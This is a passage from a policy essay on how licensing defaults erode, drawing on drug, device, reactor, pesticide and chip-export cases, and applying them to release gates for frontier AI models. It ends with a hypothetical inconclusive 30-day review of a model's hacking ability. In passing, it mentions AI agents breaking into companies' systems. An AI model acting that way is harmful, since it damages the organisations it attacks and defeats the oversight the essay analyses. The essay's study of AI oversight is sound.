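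Approving a company also doesn't settle whether to release a particular model, since even a competent developer can train one whose test results are inconclusive. Aviation regulators deal with this by certifying both the airline and the type of aircraft, and AI law could do the same for developers and models. The developer would prove its competence every few years, routine updates would go ahead unless officials objected, and only a model with a marked increase in dangerous abilities would need its own approval.

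If the company's licence were the only control, officials could stop one product only by threatening to shut down all of them. The NRC hesitated to order even a few weeks' closure of a single reactor at Davis-Besse. A regulator would find it far harder to shut down a developer with hundreds of millions of users, and the developer would know that.

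## How defaults wear down and what that implies for a release gate

When a regulator hesitates to shut down a company with millions of customers, the default changes in practice while the statute stays the same. Practice has also diverged from the law in most of the other licensing systems, sometimes becoming more lenient and sometimes stricter.

| Case | Default in law | Default in practice | Main routes of change | Who pressed | What reversed it |
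|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US | Denial | Denial, but often on one trial or indirect evidence | Conditional approval, deadlines | Patients, companies, FDA leaders | In part, a 2022 law on late trials |
| 510(k) medical devices, US | Denial until cleared | Clearance for most devices that resemble an older one | Similarity | Manufacturers | Nothing, apart from action on single products |
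| Running reactors, US | Operation under an existing licence | Operation unless danger is nearly certain | Heavier burden for withdrawal, money already spent | Owners | Nothing, though inspections increased |
| AI chips for China | Denial, then case-by-case review | Approval of about 879,000 chips in six months | A presidential decision, a new threshold | Nvidia, White House advisers | Nothing so far |
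| Pesticides, US | Denial, with the burden always on the manufacturer | Sales continue through late reviews | Conditional approval, emergency exemptions | Growers, manufacturers | Court rulings, briefly |
| New chemicals, US, since 2016 | Denial until EPA makes a finding | Long delays, with restrictions that rise and fall | Informal delay, new readings of the law | Manufacturers, environmental groups | Changes of administration |
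| Frontier AI models, US | Approval | Officials decided when two companies could release | An emergency letter, a request to wait | Security officials, Amazon and other companies | Commerce withdrew the letter's controls; later practice is secret |
| Public chatbots, China | Filing | Denial until officials accept the filing | Informal delay | The regulator | Nothing |

People mostly study licensing systems that have gone wrong, so these cases are better evidence of how defaults wear down than of how often this happens.

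### The routes of erosion

Strict defaults have weakened in eight main ways: deadlines, fees paid by applicants, conditional approval, emergency exceptions, approval based on similarity, reclassification out of scope, money already spent, and a heavier burden of proof for withdrawal than for entry.

Deadlines make an unfinished review look like a failure, and fees can make that failure expensive for the agency. When Congress introduced both for drugs in 1992, opponents charged that the FDA would depend too heavily on drug companies for money, according to Harvard Magazine. Deadlines also draw staff towards work with a due date, because companies complain when a decision is late. EPA's *Implementing the Pesticide Registration Improvement Act* (2014) reports that the agency made 98.8% of its pesticide decisions on time in fiscal year 2013, counting extensions. That same year, GAO found that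 EPA could not tell which conditionally registered pesticides still lacked data, and no company was waiting for the agency to notice a missing study.

This kind of pressure is hard to document. Internal complaints alleged that EPA was putting the 90-day limit for new chemicals ahead of safety. But the agency's inspector general found no evidence that the division explicitly judged its employees by that limit, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing.

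Conditional approvals weaken a default when the promised evidence does not arrive. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the US health department, found four drug approvals whose trials were between five and nearly twelve years late. It estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials. About 13% of all accelerated approvals had been withdrawn, half of them since January 2021. Withdrawals sped up before Congress strengthened the FDA's powers at the end of 2022, so weak powers cannot fully explain why earlier ones came so slowly.

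Most accelerated approvals don't look like Aduhelm's. The same auditors later examined 24 of them and had concerns about three, which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Two of those three drugs are now off the market, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*.

An emergency exception weakens a default when the emergency keeps returning. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Measures and Management Controls Needed to Improve EPA's Pesticide Emergency Exemption Process* (2018) counts 1,104 applications for pesticide exemptions between January 2010 and early September 2017, or about 140 a year. States had to report how much pesticide growers used, the acres treated, and any ill effects, but EPA did not use these data to measure whether the exemptions did more good than harm. EPA may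 refuse to repeat an exemption if the manufacturer has made no effort to register the use within three years (five for some minor uses). This can keep exemptions from continuing indefinitely, but it also pushes manufacturers to seek full registration, which sulfoxaflor eventually received.

When products are approved for their similarity to older ones, small differences add up, and companies can also combine features from several older products. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through a network of 50 devices in 15 official product categories, including surgical gauze and operating tables. The study looked for jumps in technology and did not try to show that they hurt anyone. Serious recalls are rare in some fields that rely on this route. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan,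 Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.2% of 3,194 such devices had been recalled, and only 0.3% in the most serious class.

Officials can also move a product out of the strict process. Between 2003 and 2007, the FDA cleared 228 devices from its highest risk class through the 510(k) route, which is mainly for moderate-risk devices, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of earlier research. Sometimes an agency narrows the scope of the process instead, as EPA did in 2010 when it limited greenhouse gas permits under the Clean Air Act to the largest sources. The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* explains that the system would have broken down if every source the act covered had needed a permit. In 2014, the Supreme Court held that EPA could not rewrite the thresholds Congress had set.

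Money already spent and a heavier burden of proof for withdrawal usually reinforce each other, because the longer a product is in use, the more people lose if it is withdrawn. The burden can deter officials before any hearing. The NRC official who sent the commissioners a draft order to shut Davis-Besse later told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue it, because he lacked a regulatory basis. Meserve answered that no senior colleague remembered him raising this doubt, and that the NRC would have issued the order if the owner had not justified waiting. Whichever account is right, the near miss did not change the rule. In 2004 GAO found that the NRC had proposed nothing to improve its decisions about when to shut a plant down.

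### How presumptions of approval tighten

Presumptions of approval also shift. Drug disasters led Congress to tighten the law in 1938 and again in 1962. Congress can also act without a disaster, as it did in 2016 when it reversed the default for new chemicals.

The executive order set a 1 August deadline for the US framework for testing AI models before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach therefore does not explain the framework's timing, even though the White House finished it weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The breach may have influenced the framework's contents, which remain secret. State legislators have so far stopped short of requiring permission.

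Informal delay can tighten a default much faster than legislation can. OpenAI said within days of the voluntary order's signing that it would comply, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic a week later, so fear of a similar letter can't explain why OpenAI joined the review. That fear could still explain why OpenAI later held back GPT-5.6 from the public, which the order did not call for. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an open question.

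If a statute tightens a default, companies can at least read and challenge the text. After an informal change, a company may not know what would satisfy officials, and outsiders may not know when the practice has ended.

### Capture, learning or too few staff

A default might weaken because companies have captured the regulator, because officials have learned that the old rule was too strict, or because the agency lacks the staff to apply it. These explanations predict different things. Captured officials would favour established companies and keep doing so after bad results. Officials who had learned the rule was too strict would have measured results before relaxing it. In an understaffed agency, more cases would end in whatever outcome the law provides when nobody acts.

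Understaffing best fits the slow changes, such as the backlogs of new chemicals and old pesticides, but poor organisation may also contribute. In 2025 GAO blamed the chemical delays on the lack of a standardised review process (Borst, 2025, *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*). By February 2026 EPA had not carried out either of GAO's two recommendations about managing the programme.

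Senior officials made deliberate exceptions for Aduhelm and the H200 chip. Political or commercial pressure explains those exceptions better than understaffing does.

*The Permit Power Revisited*, by the legal scholars Biber and Ruhl (2014), examines a different kind of abuse, in which officials exploit companies. It responds to Richard Epstein, who had called the power to issue permits a "racket", and agrees that the power is ripe for abuse but argues that he described permits incompletely. Two recent episodes fit Epstein's worry quite well: the government's 15% share of chip revenue, and the staff and computing power that Anthropic offered while its models were suspended.

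Biber and Ruhl (2016) explain how permits can protect established companies even if nobody intends it. Much of the cost of getting a permit is fixed, so it burdens small firms more, and renewing a permit is easier than getting the first one. Stan pointed out that the White House's secret framework may give large AI companies a similar advantage. But companies do not always want this protection. Chemical manufacturers have lobbied for years against slow reviews of new products, even though the delays protect the old products that many of them sell.

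Officials clearly learned something from HIV drugs, where the indirect measure proved reliable. They could not have learned much from pesticide exemptions without measuring the results. Learning explains less of the erosion of defaults than agencies might like, mainly because they often failed to collect or use the evidence.

Biber and Ruhl also offer a test for whether a looser rule is justified, whatever caused it. They distinguish general permits, under which an activity is allowed until the agency prohibits it, from specific permits, under which it is prohibited until the agency allows it. General permits suit activities with little risk and little variation from case to case, while specific permits suit those with high risk and wide variation. By this test, quick approval makes sense for a copy of a registered pesticide but not for a new kind of hip implant. Biber and Ruhl accept political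 resistance as one reason to loosen a rule but advise against relying on it alone, because it can lead an agency to lower its standards.

### Which routes carry over to AI models

Approval by similarity is the most obvious danger for AI because developers update models often. Suppose a law requires a full review only when an update raises a model's success rate at a dangerous task by more than 5 percentage points over the previous version. Ten updates of 4 points each could take the rate from 10% to 50% without a review. If the law instead compared each update with the last version that had a full review, the second update would trigger a full review. The rule would also have to cover combinations, since a developer could connect a reviewed model to new tools, much as the da Vinci Si combined features of older devices.

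Under Biber and Ruhl's test, a general permit could cover small updates as long as they stayed close to a reviewed version. A model with new dangerous abilities would need a specific permit.

Reclassification is a danger because definitions of a frontier model go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of training compute, which measured capability better when most of it went into pretraining. Its own definition covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition keeps up with technology, but a model can fall outside it because competitors have improved, even though it is no less dangerous. A system trained on specialised data might also be dangerous in one field but score too low on general tests to qualify.

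A release gate does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. By the time the developer applies to release a model, it has already paid for the training, and its staff may have relied on the model for months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving the first check earlier, in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and perhaps eventually need approval. Like Salvador's scheme, this would reduce the pressure from money already spent, but officials would still have to check the finished model.

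A conditional approval protects the public only if unfavorable evidence can still lead to withdrawal. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so a conditional approval to publish them is in effect final. An expiry date also has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

A rival's release works like a medical device that was on sale before 1976. Other developers can compare their models with it, even though no regulator may ever have reviewed it. An authority could accept evidence that a second model adds less harm because the rival's is already available, without treating the rival's release as evidence that either model is safe.

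Fees are a smaller concern for now, because federal agencies pay for AI reviews from their existing budgets. But agencies could become dependent in much the same way if they come to rely on staff and computing power from the companies they review.

### An inconclusive review on day 30

Suppose a developer submits a model that it plans to run on its own servers. A government reviewer has 30 days to find out whether an unskilled attacker could use it to break into a hospital's network. By day 30, the model has succeeded in 2 of 40 simulated attacks, both times after a tester gave it a hint. The testers estimate that the chance it is dangerous in this way is between 5% and 30%. The law allows release if the chance is below 10%, so the evidence does not settle the question. No one knows yet that more testing will raise the estimate to 20% on day 50.

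If the reviewer's silence counts as approval, the model goes on sale on day 31. This is close to the real American arrangement, in which the government has no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). On day 50 the reviewer has evidence that would have justified a refusal on day 30. But customers now depend on the model, and if the reviewer has to prove that it is more likely dangerous than not, a 20% chance of danger is not enough. The main threat is therefore that withdrawing a model requires stronger proof than refusing it. The developer also has a reason to answer questions slowly during the review. Officials who foresee these problems may privately ask the developer to wait, which turns the presumption of approval into an informal presumption of denial.

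If silence counts as refusal, the model stays off the market on day 31, and the result on day 50 supports that outcome. But if a rival releases a similar model on day 40, the developer starts losing customers, and the reviewer has already missed its deadline. The main threat to this default is conditional approval, which would relieve both of them by letting the developer start selling and promise to finish the tests later. The developer might also resubmit the model as a minor update to an approved one. To resist this pressure, the law could forbid conditional approval when the missing evidence concerns the danger itself, and let the reviewer extend the deadline once if it publishes its reasons.

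Under a **limited release with a fixed expiry**, 200 organisations may use the model through the developer's servers from day 31. Their access ends on day 120 unless the reviewer finds that the chance of danger is below 10%. After the result on day 50, the reviewer can let the permission lapse, or end it early if the danger seems urgent. Biber and Ruhl note that an agency can let a permit expire without following any procedure, but may have to hold a public hearing to revoke one.

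The main threat to a limited release is routine renewal, which weakened the expiry dates of European pesticide approvals. By day 120 the 200 organisations will have built the model into their work, and some will say they need it to defend against an attack already under way. The law could allow a single renewal, and only after the developer had completed tests that the reviewer specified on day 30. The tests are needed because trusted organisations do not use the model to attack hospitals, so three months without an incident would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

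For a model on the developer's own servers, limited release looks like the best of these rules. The developer can earn some revenue while testing continues, and access ends if officials do nothing. If the developer wants to publish the weights, only a rule that treats silence as refusal leaves the reviewer a decision to make on day 50.
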